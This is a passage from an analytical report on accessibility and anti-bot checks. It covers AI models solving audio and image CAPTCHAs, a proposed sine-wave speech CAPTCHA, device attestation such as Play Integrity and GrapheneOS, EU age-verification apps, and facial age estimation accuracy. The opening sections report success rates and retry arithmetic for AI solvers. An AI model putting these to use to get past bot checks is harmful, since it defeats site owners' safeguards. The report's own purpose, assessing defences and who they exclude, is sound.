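The best solver beat people on two schemes, Google's and Character, even when the results were interpreted as favourably to people as possible. For Google, the choice of solver hardly matters, since nine of the ten combinations of model and prompt scored above 74%. People did clearly better on three schemes, and the Telephone result was inconclusive. Only some audio puzzles are therefore now harder for people than for machines, but these include Google's, which blind users are most likely to meet.

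The test probably overstates how well the puzzles resist machines, because two of the three sound models have only 7 billion parameters and far stronger models exist at the end of 2026. Results for Character also suggest that a design can quickly become easy for machines. In 2020 Google's speech recogniser transcribed one in nine Character puzzles, and in 2026 the GPT-4o transcription models solved more than 93% without being trained for the task. The two teams produced their recordings separately, so the comparison is rough.

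AI models can now solve some image puzzles too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models and model settings, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 18 types of visual puzzle. The models solved 42.3% on the first try on average, and the stronger commercial ones solved 50 to 60%. They were reliable at recognising things, such as picking out an animal, but averaged below 20% on most of the puzzle types that required placing a dot exactly, clicking objects in order or counting dice.

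A bot's first-try score understates how often it gets through, because it can try again. Wang and colleagues treat each attempt as independent, so a solver with success rate *p* gets through within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 42.3% success rate and three attempts, that probability is 81%. Blind participants in a 2009 study had a similar first-try rate but gained little from repeating, so allowing three attempts may help a bot more than a blind user.

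Some of the software that can solve CAPTCHAs also helps blind people use the web. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents used AI to describe images and 41% used it for guidance with online tasks. CAPTCHAs are meant to tell people from programs, so they cannot correctly classify a blind woman who asks an AI assistant which squares contain a car.

### Sound illusions

Ding and colleagues propose a new audio puzzle to restore the gap between human and AI performance. It uses sine-wave speech, which reduces a recorded phrase to a few whistling tones that follow the main frequencies of the voice. Most people hear only whistles until they learn the phrase, and then they hear the words. The puzzle plays a normal recording first and asks the user to pick the whistled clip that matches it. Every human tester succeeded on the first try, and every AI solver failed on every puzzle.

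The human result is promising. Three testers tried each of 30 puzzles, and none of the 90 trials failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. However, the testers were volunteers on a video call, and the system gives users a short training session. The normal recording is also essential, because without it at least one tester needed more than three tries on 29 of the 30 puzzles.

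The 0% success rate for machines is much weaker evidence. Thirty puzzles are too few to distinguish a solver that never succeeds from one that succeeds 5% of the time, and checking the 0.01% target would take about 30,000. Since users choose from a small set of clips, a solver that guessed should sometimes be right. Zero successes across all solvers may mean that some failed to give usable answers, which an attacker could fix.

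Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a solver trained on sine-wave speech. They suggest changing the transformation regularly or combining it with other illusions. A crude program that used only loudness solved every puzzle in an early version, but it solved none after the researchers degraded the clips at random. Earlier audio CAPTCHAs resisted the software of their day until the next generation solved them, and the same will probably happen to this one. Until then, it could be a real improvement for blind users who hear well.

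### Raising the cost of abuse

People who run websites can reply that a CAPTCHA works if it makes abuse cost more than it earns. Wang and colleagues cite prices of 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle from services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, with 80 to 90% accuracy. At those prices, creating 100,000 accounts would cost between $500 and $2,000. That is enough to stop a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per account, but trivial for someone reselling concert tickets.

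This is a good argument, and it makes the headline numbers about AI less important. Bot operators could always pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so an AI solver that succeeds half the time does not by itself ruin the protection. Wang and colleagues found that models solve recognition puzzles at roughly the cost and speed of human services, so the price of getting through is about the same as before. That price will matter less as models get cheaper, but some sites receive so much low-value spam that adding even a fraction of a cent to the cost of each attempt is worthwhile.

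The weakness of the argument is that an attacker who fails a puzzle loses a fraction of a cent and tries again, while a blind person who fails may lose the account, the ticket or the course. A site can also make abuse expensive without testing anybody's sight or hearing. It can make a suspicious visitor's computer do a slow calculation before the page loads, though this also delays people with old machines, or it can limit how many messages a new account may send.

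Attackers can choose the audio puzzle even if they can see. If it is easier than the visual one, it determines how hard the whole site is to attack, which gives the owner a motive to withdraw it. W3C reports that the second version of Google's CAPTCHA sometimes won't play the audio and gives a message that the user's network may be sending automated queries. Blind users then have no other way in.

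### Accessibility rules and replacements

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) normally require a text equivalent for every picture, but they make an exception for CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA needs only a label identifying it as one and an alternative that uses a different sense. A picture CAPTCHA with an audio alternative therefore complies even if most blind people fail the audio puzzle.

W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains a rule on logging in that WCAG 2.2 added. A site may not require people to remember, solve or transcribe something at any step of a login unless it offers either another method without such a test or a tool that helps with it, such as a password manager. An audio puzzle that the user has to transcribe does not count as the other method, so a login page that offers only distorted text and its spoken version breaks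 the rule.

The rule has two gaps for blind users. It covers logging in to an existing account but not signing up, where sites have most reason to fear bots. It also exempts tests that only ask people to recognise objects, such as "select all images with cars". A login page with an image grid and an audio alternative can therefore comply with both rules, even though a blind user can use only the audio. W3C advises sites to avoid such grids where they can, and its *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter version of the rule without the exemption.

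The exemption also covers the weakest puzzles, since Wang and colleagues found that models do best at object recognition. The tasks that still stop most models, such as counting dice, require more than recognition and would probably not qualify. A site that follows both the accessibility rule and the security evidence has little reason to keep a puzzle on its login page.

W3C favours login methods that don't require users to remember or transcribe anything. Browsers can fill in passwords, users can paste codes, and a person can confirm a login with a fingerprint, a PIN or a USB key. Its CAPTCHA note recommends using the least demanding method that can tell humans from bots. One such method is the honeypot, a form field that people are meant to leave empty and bots tend to fill in. Hilton's hotel loyalty site labels its field as for robots only, so that screen reader users know to skip it.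 Spam filters can later catch much of what bots still manage to submit.

W3C prefers background scoring to puzzles because users don't have to do anything, but scoring reduces privacy and can misjudge people who browse unusually. W3C reports that Google's tick-box CAPTCHA often fell back to a traditional puzzle when people navigated by keyboard, as many screen reader users do, and that blocking cookies could have the same effect. Disabled people may also not want a company to infer their disability from how they browse.

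Privacy Pass, which the internet company Cloudflare supports, reduces the number of puzzles a user must solve without building a profile of her. When she solves one, she receives a batch of digital tokens, which her browser uses on later sites without revealing who she is. A blind user who cannot solve the first puzzle gains nothing unless the issuer accepts other evidence. Google's phone-based replacement for puzzles and proofs of personhood remove the puzzle altogether, but they require a recognised device or a trusted issuer instead.

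## Device attestation and phones without Google software

Device attestation relies on evidence from the phone, usually collected without the user noticing, rather than on the user's sight or hearing, so it could spare blind people audio CAPTCHAs. It also shuts out people whose phones fail the check, even though some of those phones are better protected than phones that pass.

### From a hardware key to a server's decision

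Suppose a bank wants to check whether a customer's Android phone runs trustworthy software. Its server sends the bank's app a random number, which the app passes to the phone's protected hardware. The hardware creates a new cryptographic key that never leaves it and returns a signed certificate for the key. According to the documentation for Yivi, an identity-wallet app, the certificate records the random number, the type of hardware holding the key, the app that requested the key and the phone's state at startup.

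The start-up record depends on verified boot, a feature that checks, when the phone starts, that the operating system has a valid signature. An owner who unlocks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, can run unsigned software, but the certificate shows that the bootloader is unlocked.

The server now checks the chain of signatures, which leads back to a root certificate that Google publishes. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so nobody can reuse an old certificate. It also checks a list of revoked keys, in case someone has extracted a signing key from a phone. Then it applies the bank's rule about which systems to accept.

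Android's standard hardware attestation lets each service decide which operating systems to accept. The certificate shows whether a phone runs the manufacturer's system or one signed by somebody else, and it includes a fingerprint of the signing key. The GrapheneOS project, which makes a hardened version of Android, publishes these fingerprints for the 21 Google Pixel devices it supports. A bank that adds them to its list can accept GrapheneOS and still refuse every system it doesn't know.

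To keep such a list, the bank has to decide for itself which systems to include and add new fingerprints whenever a project supports another phone. Open attestation also fails on some old or cheap phones. Only models launched with Android 8 or later have had to include it, and GrapheneOS notes that some low-quality models shipped with broken versions.

### What Play Integrity requires

Google offers developers a ready-made alternative, the Play Integrity API. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). Google's servers assess the phone and send the app's developer a verdict on whether the app is the genuine version, whether it came from Google Play and whether the phone is certified.

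Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines a certified device as one that has passed hundreds of Google's compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and shipped with Google's anti-malware software. The device verdict has three levels, and Google tightened all three for newer versions of Android in May 2025.

| Verdict | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
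|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device that supports hardware attestation; the bootloader may be unlocked and the system uncertified | The weakest level, without the hardware requirement |
| Device | A certified phone with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's certified system, confirmed by hardware | A certified phone, confirmed by hardware where possible and otherwise by software |
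| Strong | Everything for the device verdict, plus security updates to every part of the system within the last year | A certified phone, confirmed by hardware; no recent update needed |

Developers receive the device verdict by default and can opt in to the other two. On Android 13 and later, they get those optional verdicts only if Google Play installed or updated the app. A customer with a new, fully patched Pixel therefore cannot get a strong verdict if the bank's app came from another source.

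Play Integrity itself blocks nobody, as Google maintains, because developers decide what to do with its verdicts. But a developer who relies on the device verdict adopts Google's list of acceptable systems, which does not include GrapheneOS. Developers could write a different list by using hardware attestation directly, but Google presents Play Integrity as a way to avoid the complexity of doing so.

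### GrapheneOS and the banks

GrapheneOS keeps the bootloader locked and preserves Android's separation between apps. GrapheneOS's *Releases* lists more than 40 updates between January and late September 2026. Yet a GrapheneOS phone can get only the basic verdict, so apps that require the device verdict reject it.

Google Wallet does not allow contactless payments on custom versions of Android. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the GrapheneOS project called this rule a "phony security check". The project lists other payment apps that work, including Curve Pay in Britain and the European Economic Area and Mercado Pago in Latin America, but it has found far fewer for North America, where about 35% of its users live.

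A bank can also restrict one feature and leave the rest open. Since mid-October 2026, users of the Dutch ASN Bank have complained that its app intermittently blocks Wero, a European payment service, on GrapheneOS and other uncertified systems. The app still opens and shows their accounts, according to *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), which found no announcement from the bank.

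The makers of GrapheneOS argue that the refusals have no security justification. The strong verdict uses the same hardware attestation that any bank could check directly, and a direct check would also show how recent the phone's security updates are. They conclude that apps that refuse GrapheneOS are protecting Google's business, since the real obstacle is that the project does not license Google's apps. The technical argument is sound, but the motive is harder to establish, since a bank may choose Google's service only because it is easier to set up.

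The case for certification depends on whom the bank is worried about. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists tampered apps, emulated phones and malware that captures the screen among the threats the service detects. Customers rarely know whether their phones are safe, and a bank's fraud team cannot study every version of Android that hobbyists have built. Certification gives the bank one rule that covers thousands of models. Google cannot assure the bank that an uncertified phone isn't relaying requests for another machine.

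But Google advises developers to combine a verdict with other signals and respond in degrees, for instance by limiting what a less trusted phone may do or asking its owner for another proof, rather than treating the verdict as a simple yes or no. It also warns that large-scale abusers commonly use genuine phones to produce valid verdicts for bots. A bank that refuses all uncertified phones therefore turns away GrapheneOS users without stopping attackers who use genuine phones.

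### When an unpatched phone passes

The device verdict does not require a recent update on any version of Android. A certified phone last updated three years ago can still pass, while an uncertified phone running GrapheneOS fails even if it was updated last week.

The strong verdict only partly fixes this. A certified phone on Android 13 loses it once its last update is more than a year old, but a phone on Android 12 can keep it without any updates. If a bank required the strong verdict from everyone, an old phone that no longer gets updates might pass on Android 12 but fail on Android 13.

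Google partly allows for differences between Android versions. It ranks a strong verdict on Android 12 no higher than a device verdict on Android 13, and it tells developers which version a phone runs so that they can apply different rules. The GrapheneOS project complains that Google's checks let through phones that haven't been patched in more than a decade. This is plausible because the service still supports Android 6, released in 2015, though many apps require a newer version.

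Whether the gap matters depends on the attacker. If a bank fears that thieves will break into customers' phones, missing patches are a serious weakness and certification is poor evidence of safety. A games company worried about players modifying its app to cheat is guarding against the phone's owner, so a locked, known system matters more than recent patches. Open attestation can address both concerns because the certificate identifies the system and the app and gives the date of the last patch.

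### The reCAPTCHA QR code

In April 2026 Google introduced Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which it calls the next evolution of reCAPTCHA. It is meant to recognise AI agents as well as ordinary bots. According to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*, a visitor whose activity looks suspicious, such as someone placing a risky order, sees a QR code to scan with a smartphone. An Android phone needs Google Play Services version 25.41.30 or newer, and an Apple device needs iOS 15 or newer.

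*Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (Android Authority, May 2026) reported that the QR code would replace the image puzzles in such cases, so phones without Google's software would fail the check by default. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, that companies could use the check to block people who run independent versions of Android.

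On its support page, Google calls the QR check an experimental challenge in preview and tells users who cannot complete it to click a button for a visual or audio puzzle instead. People whose phones lack Google software fail the QR check, but they are not locked out of the website as long as those buttons remain.

There is a good case for trying the check. AI software now solves many puzzles, and a genuine phone costs an attacker far more than solving a puzzle does, especially if Google limits how often one phone can pass. The check could also help some blind people. On a recent iPhone, they can tap a "Click to Verify" button without transcribing anything, but when browsing on a laptop they would have to aim their phone's camera at a code they cannot see.

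Bots can also choose the fallback, a weakness it shares with the audio alternative to a picture puzzle. Google has not announced plans to withdraw the puzzles or make them harder for visitors who decline to scan, but a site owner who paid for the new check would have reason to want either change.

If the puzzles did disappear, GrapheneOS users would be a small share of the people locked out, because nobody without a smartphone could scan the code, including people who rely on a library computer. Blind people without smartphones already depend on the audio puzzles that most blind volunteers fail.

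Google is also testing a check that asks visitors to wave or make other gestures at a webcam. This check also offers visual and audio puzzles to people who cannot complete it, according to *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026).

### The EU's age-verification app

The European Union has developed an app that lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their name or date of birth. The dispute over its device requirements began in July 2025, when a Reddit user noticed a line in the project's public code about plans to use Google Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent in future versions to check the app and the phone. The post *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* urged the project to drop the plan because it would make Europeans dependent on American companies.

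Many readers concluded that adults would need a Google account and a Google-approved phone to pass an age check in Europe. Scytales, the company developing the EU's age verification app, replied that Google's Play Integrity was one option among several and that Android's own key attestation would probably be another, according to Biometric Update's *EU Age Verification app integrity checks won't depend on Google, Apple*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the project's documentation also advised against relying only on Google's or Apple's services for security checks.

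The project's later guide of 30 April, EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Production Hardening* (2026), leaves decisions about device checks to the publisher of each national version. It tells publishers to evaluate Play Integrity but does not require them to use it, and it warns that aggressive blocking of modified phones can exclude legitimate users. It argues that the app's security should be proportionate and leave it available on a broad range of phones, because the app stores little more than the fact that its holder is over 18.

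The guide likewise recommends keeping keys in StrongBox, Android's most isolated key storage, but accepts the more common protected area of the phone's main processor. Requiring StrongBox would rule out many otherwise suitable phones.

Other project documents are stricter. The EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Going to Production*, a checklist for publishers, includes adding device-integrity checks, such as key attestation, Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest, to every process that issues a proof of age. Under the checklist, signs of a modified phone should feed into a risk assessment but should not block the user on their own.

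Linuxiac's *EU Age Verification Project Mandates Hardware-Bound Attestation* (2026) reports that a project maintainer confirmed in August 2026 that hardware-bound attestation is compulsory. The requirement is meant to stop people copying a proof of age to another phone, for instance from an adult's phone to a teenager's. Keys can be stored in hardware without the server having to approve the whole operating system, so GrapheneOS could in principle qualify. But issuers are expected to deal only with apps on a list kept by the European Commission, so they may all refuse an app that a volunteer compiles from the public code. The project promised a security review that might clarify how strict the final apps will be.

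The European Commission declared the EU's age verification app ready for deployment in April and aimed to make it available to citizens by the end of the year (*Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app*, 2026). Demand may grow quickly, because the EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and use the app to check ages, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026).

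As of December 2026, EU rules for the app require hardware-held keys but not Play Integrity, and each country's publisher decides who fails the check. National identity wallets may matter more. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would make these wallets the long-term means of proving age. Some of them depend on Google.

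The documentation for Germany's wallet, from the interior ministry (BMI), requires a strong verdict on Android 13 and later but only a device verdict on Android 9 to 12. A phone stuck on Android 12 could therefore pass without recent updates, while an Android 13 phone last updated just over a year ago would fail. A post on the wallet's public forum, *Question regarding Android App Attestation*, quotes the documentation as saying the service cannot work without Google Play Services, and asks whether the developers plan an alternative for GrapheneOS. An older version of Italy's specification, *Wallet Attestation*, also required a check through the app-store vendor.

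Waag, a Dutch research institute, objects that such wallets make public services dependent on private companies. The apps for Denmark's MitID and Norway's BankID, two established digital identities, work only on Android or iOS, but Biometric Update notes that people can use a physical authenticator device instead. This option helps GrapheneOS users and people without smartphones.

### Choice and circumstance

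People who install GrapheneOS do so knowing that some apps won't work on it, and most could reinstall the original system. People whose phones have stopped receiving updates, or who bought a phone without Google's software because it was cheap, may not know there is a problem until an app doesn't work. The two groups need different remedies, and the size of one is known much better than the size of the other.

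| People shut out | Why they fail | Best available estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Users of custom systems | The system lacks Google's certification | No total; GrapheneOS publishes only regional shares |
| Owners of certified phones without recent updates | They miss the strong verdict on Android 13 and later | Strong verdicts fell by about 14.5% when Google added the update rule |
| Owners of phones sold without Google's software | They lack Google Play Services | Unknown |
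| People without a smartphone | They have nothing to attest | About 32% of adults worldwide |

The 14.5% is Google's estimate for the average app, and the change may have been much larger or smaller for some apps. It suggests that requiring the strong verdict shuts out about one in seven of the newer phones that used to earn it. The same 2025 changes reduced device verdicts by only about 0.4%, so an app that requires the device verdict shuts out far fewer people because of age alone. Neither figure includes phones that were already failing, such as those running GrapheneOS.

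Google advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before enforcing them, which would let a bank estimate how many customers it would lose through enforcement. However, the estimate would include only phones that already have the app. Someone whose phone never had Google Play may not have been able to install it, and so would not be counted.

The groups are also hard to separate. Some people install LineageOS, a volunteer-built version of Android, to keep an old phone secure after the manufacturer has stopped updating it, and the phone would then fail certification. Other phones were never certified. Signaturgruppen's *Device requirements*, for an authenticator app, lists phones sold without Google's licence as unsupported, alongside phones that somebody has tampered with.

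Open attestation would mainly help people who chose a well-maintained alternative operating system. It would do little for owners of phones with broken attestation hardware, which is why GrapheneOS suggests that developers accept either a hardware certificate or a Play Integrity verdict. People without a smartphone need a fallback that doesn't require a phone.

### Who should keep the list

Unified Attestation, a European project, would replace Google's judgement with a shared list of approved operating systems. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, the makers of GrapheneOS have called on app developers to boycott it. They object that phone vendors would manage the list and could decide which competing systems may run people's apps.

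The objection doesn't account for a practical advantage of a shared list. Under open attestation, every bank has to evaluate every alternative system, and most will probably not bother. With a shared list, one body could evaluate each system once, and a small project would make one application instead of hundreds. This advantage depends on who runs the body. Vendors who sell phones with their own systems have a conflict of interest. An independent assessor with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce it.

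The makers of GrapheneOS want app developers to check the hardware certificates themselves. This avoids a central gatekeeper, but it favours systems that developers know well enough to list. GrapheneOS has published its keys, and it has thousands of lines of documentation and users who can ask developers to support it. A newer system might be just as secure but get no reply from developers.

In 2022 Apple and Cloudflare introduced Private Access Tokens, which use Privacy Pass to spare owners of iPhones and Macs from CAPTCHAs on the web. When a website asks for a token, Apple confirms that the request comes from a genuine Apple device, and a separate company such as Cloudflare issues the token. As with other Privacy Pass tokens, the website does not learn who the visitor is, and Apple does not learn which site she is visiting. A blind iPhone user can therefore get in without having to solve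 even one CAPTCHA beforehand.

A visitor without an Apple device gets the ordinary puzzle, so the tokens alone shut nobody out. But websites could come to treat a missing token as suspicious. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the makers of GrapheneOS, who expect Google to bring attestation to the web as Apple has, and warn that the two companies will gradually lock out other hardware and systems. Google abandoned an earlier scheme for attesting browsers, Web Environment Integrity, in November 2023. If most visitors could present a token from Apple or Google, a site owner would have little reason to maintain a good puzzle for the rest.

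## Facial age estimation

Facial age estimation software guesses a person's age from a picture without identifying them. It needs only a camera, so it can admit adults who have no identity document, bank account or credit card. Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans use it, and shops have tried it at supermarket self-checkouts, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. The software rarely rejects a 40-year-old, but services usually set it to reject most adults in their early twenties. It also misjudges some groups more than others.

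### How software turns a face into an age

Developers train a neural network on a very large set of photographs of people whose ages they know. The network converts each photograph into numbers that describe the face and calculates an age from them. Training adjusts the network's settings little by little to shrink the gap between its estimates and the true ages. The network learns whatever patterns go with age in its photographs, without hand-written rules about features such as wrinkles or jawlines. It therefore has less to learn from for kinds of faces that rarely appear in those photographs.

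Before the network estimates an age, one program finds the head in the camera's picture and another checks that the head is a living person's, not a printed photograph, according to PPC Land. The site then compares the estimate with a cut-off. Because estimates are imprecise, the cut-off is usually a challenge age above the legal limit, commonly 25 for a limit of 18. Anyone who appears younger than 25 has to use a fallback, such as a document scan, a credit card or a digital identity wallet.

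A site can estimate age without keeping the picture. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. PPC Land describes a 2026 position paper in which researchers probed 14 age-estimation models and found that the models' internal data fell far short of what is needed to identify someone.

Facial age estimation clearly raises coverage, one of the three shares that make up the exclusion rate, because more people have a camera than an accepted document. More people may also be willing to try it, because it reveals less about them than showing a passport. The share who pass depends on what errors the software makes.

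### Why the average error says little about one person

Vendors usually describe that error with a single figure, the mean absolute error. For each person in a test, the tester takes the difference between the estimated age *e* and the true age *a*, ignores whether the estimate was too high or too low, and averages the results over all *n* people:

MAE = (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + … + |eₙ − aₙ|) / n

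Two programs with the same mean absolute error can admit different numbers of children. Suppose one program misses the ages of ten 17-year-olds by two years each, while another gets eight of them exactly right and estimates the other two at 27. Both have a mean absolute error of two years, but with a challenge age of 25, the first admits none of the children and the second admits two.

Real products with the same average error can also admit very different shares of underage users. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports on NIST's continuing test of age estimation programs, and its August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. On the same photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds, the algorithms from ROC and Neurotechnology both had a mean absolute error of 3.2 years. With a challenge age of 25, ROC's admitted 6.8% of 17-year-olds and Neurotechnology's admitted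 16.9%. The researchers warn that mean absolute error is the wrong measure for pass-or-fail checks because it doesn't show how many estimates are far too high.

An average over many people also hides errors that recur for the same person. The NIST team ran the software on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself in the same pose nearly every day since 2000. The estimates varied from day to day, but all six algorithms in the first round of testing overestimated his age, typically by around five years. Trying again would seldom help an adult whose age the software consistently underestimates.

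### A limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25

A simplified model shows what the challenge age does. Assume that the estimates for people of any given age form a bell curve centred on their true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The mean absolute error is then about 2.4 years (0.8 × 3), which is close to the best results in the NIST test for people aged 18 to 24. The chance that someone of true age *a* appears younger than the challenge age *T* is

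P(rejected) = Φ((T − a) / 3)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. For a 30-year-old and a challenge age of 25, (25 − 30)/3 is −1.67, and 4.8% of the curve lies below that. The same sum gives 84.1% for a 22-year-old and 97.7% for a 19-year-old. A 16-year-old gets in only if the estimate is at least nine years too high, which happens about once in 740 attempts.

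| Challenge age | 19-year-olds rejected | 22-year-olds rejected | 30-year-olds rejected | 16-year-olds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36.9% | 9.1% | under 0.1% | 25.2% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 25.2% | under 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 22 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 4.8% | 0.13% |
| 28 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 25.2% | under 0.01% |

Each step down the table turns away more adults and admits fewer children. Most of the rejections at 25 result from the challenge age rather than software errors, since a 22-year-old correctly estimated to be 22 still fails. More accurate software would therefore do little for young adults unless the service also lowered the challenge age.

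The fallback for adults rejected by a face check is usually a document, so face checks help few of the youngest adults who lack one. Suppose that one adult in ten, at every age, has no document or other way to prove their age. A site that accepted only documents would shut out 10% of each age group. Adding a face check with a challenge age of 25 would cut that to 0.5% of 30-year-olds, but only to 8.4% of 22-year-olds and 9.8% of 19-year-olds.

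### What NIST has measured

NIST runs the vendors' software on its own computers, using about 11 million photographs from US visa applications, immigration offices, arrests and border crossings. Between 2014 and 2024 the lowest mean absolute error on the visa photographs fell from 4.3 to 3.1 years. NIST last updated its results on 29 July 2026, according to PPC Land.

The table gives results from the August 2025 edition for good-quality photographs taken at immigration offices, with a challenge age of 25. The acceptance rates are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth. The last column weights every age from 18 to 71 equally.

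| Algorithm | 14-year-olds accepted | 16-year-olds accepted | 17-year-olds accepted | 19-year-olds accepted | All adults rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve model above | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Idemia (002) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Regula (000) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| Yoti (003) | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2% |
| Neurotechnology (001) | 5.8% | 12.0% | 16.9% | 24.3% | 14.0% |

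Even the better algorithms accepted 16-year-olds six to nine times as often as the bell curve predicts, because very large overestimates are more common than the curve implies. The curve predicts how often adults are rejected much more accurately. Software that made no errors would still reject 13.0% of adults in this test, because seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are under 25.

Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 reduced the proportion of 17-year-olds Regula's algorithm accepted, from 2.4% to 0.5%, and increased the proportion of adults it rejected, from 12.6% to 19.0%. With Yoti's algorithm, the proportion of 17-year-olds accepted fell from 6.7% to 1.9%, and the proportion of adults rejected rose from 9.2% to 15.2%.

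Differences by sex and birthplace are large. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds accepted at a challenge age of 25.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula (000) | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Yoti (003) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
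| ROC (001) | 14% | 10% | 0.3% | 5% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Jumio (000) | 25% | 10% | 16% | 4% | 1.9% | 11% |

The margins of error reach four points for some groups, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between East African girls and boys is far too wide to be due to chance. NIST also found exceptions, including a few algorithms that accepted boys more often than girls. Average error follows the same pattern, at 1.8 years for Eastern European men and 3.3 years for East African women (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*, slide presentation).

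Developers have narrowed some of these gaps. Among 17-year-old boys, Neurotechnology's first algorithm accepted 84% of West Africans and 6% of Eastern Europeans. Its next one accepted 10% of West Africans, but both algorithms accepted about 37% of East Asians. By February 2026 the lowest average error for West African men was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

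Rankings change quickly. Dermalog's two algorithms in the 2025 edition accepted 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds. In the update of 15 May 2026, its latest algorithm had the lowest false acceptance rate in NIST's challenge-25 comparison, at 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The 1.7% may not be comparable with the 13% and 15%, because results vary with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold, as Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

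### Vendors' figures and independent ones

The British company Yoti, one of the best-known vendors, reports a mean absolute error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, according to POST. When NIST tested a Yoti algorithm in October 2024, its error for ages 13 to 16 was 1.88 years, the lowest of any vendor, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Yoti's 2025 algorithm had an error of 4.3 years for 18- to 24-year-olds on webcam pictures taken by US border officers, compared with 3.3 years on immigration-office photographs and 2.4 on police mugshots.

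Yoti's own figure may be accurate. NIST tests software on stored photographs, not in live sessions where an app can tell a user to move closer or find better light. A company testing its own product under good conditions should expect lower errors. A service still needs to know how well the software works for its own customers, some of whom have old phones or poor lighting.

The UK Home Office's public guide *Facial age estimation* (2026) puts the error of the best systems at about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. POST quotes a 2026 study in which Britain's science and technology department warned that even software with an average error of one to two years could mistake a 16-year-old for an 18-year-old.

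### The Australian trial

Australia's government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before its age limit of 16 for social media took effect. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Its researchers used laboratory tests, interviews, school trials and mystery shoppers, according to the trial's website. The school trials were valuable because they included teenagers close to the age limit.

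The government presented the final report as proof that the technology was effective, but the report's claims about ages near 16 were more qualified. Identity Week's *Australia's under 16 social media ban* quotes its statement that false negatives are "inevitable" and that other methods will have to correct them.

In June 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported that face scans in an Australian trial came within 18 months of a user's age only 85% of the time, according to *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*, a news report archived by News Sniffer. ABC also reported that some software had estimated teenagers to be in their twenties and thirties. If the other 15% of estimates were split evenly between too high and too low, about one in 13 children aged fourteen and a half would appear to be 16 or over, and about one in 13 aged seventeen and a half would appear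 to be under 16 and lose an account they were entitled to keep.

The ABC's two findings also fit badly with a bell curve. If errors followed one and 85% of estimates were within 18 months of the true age, only about one in 16,000 estimates would be at least four years too high. Teenagers estimated to be 30 are evidence of the same rare, large errors seen in the NIST results.

A challenge age is harder to use when the minimum age is 16 than when it is 18. A platform that set the challenge age at 19 would send nearly every 16- and 17-year-old to a fallback check, and many of them have no driving licence or credit card. Without a buffer, the platform has to accept more errors, both admitting under-16s and blocking people who are old enough. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* examines chains of checks as a way to reduce errors and include more people.

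The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* lists among its main findings that systems performed "broadly consistently" across demographic groups, including Indigenous populations. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The software was more likely to misjudge young people from these backgrounds as over the age limit, and older ones as under it.

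The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The trial's report found no significant disparity between groups defined by skin tone, and neither Indigenous nor south-east Asian people form a single skin-tone group. A gap can also be real but too small, or measured on too few people, to be statistically significant. But an Aboriginal 17-year-old cannot work out from "broadly consistently" how likely she is to lose her account, and the summary would have been more useful if it had named the groups for which the software did worse.

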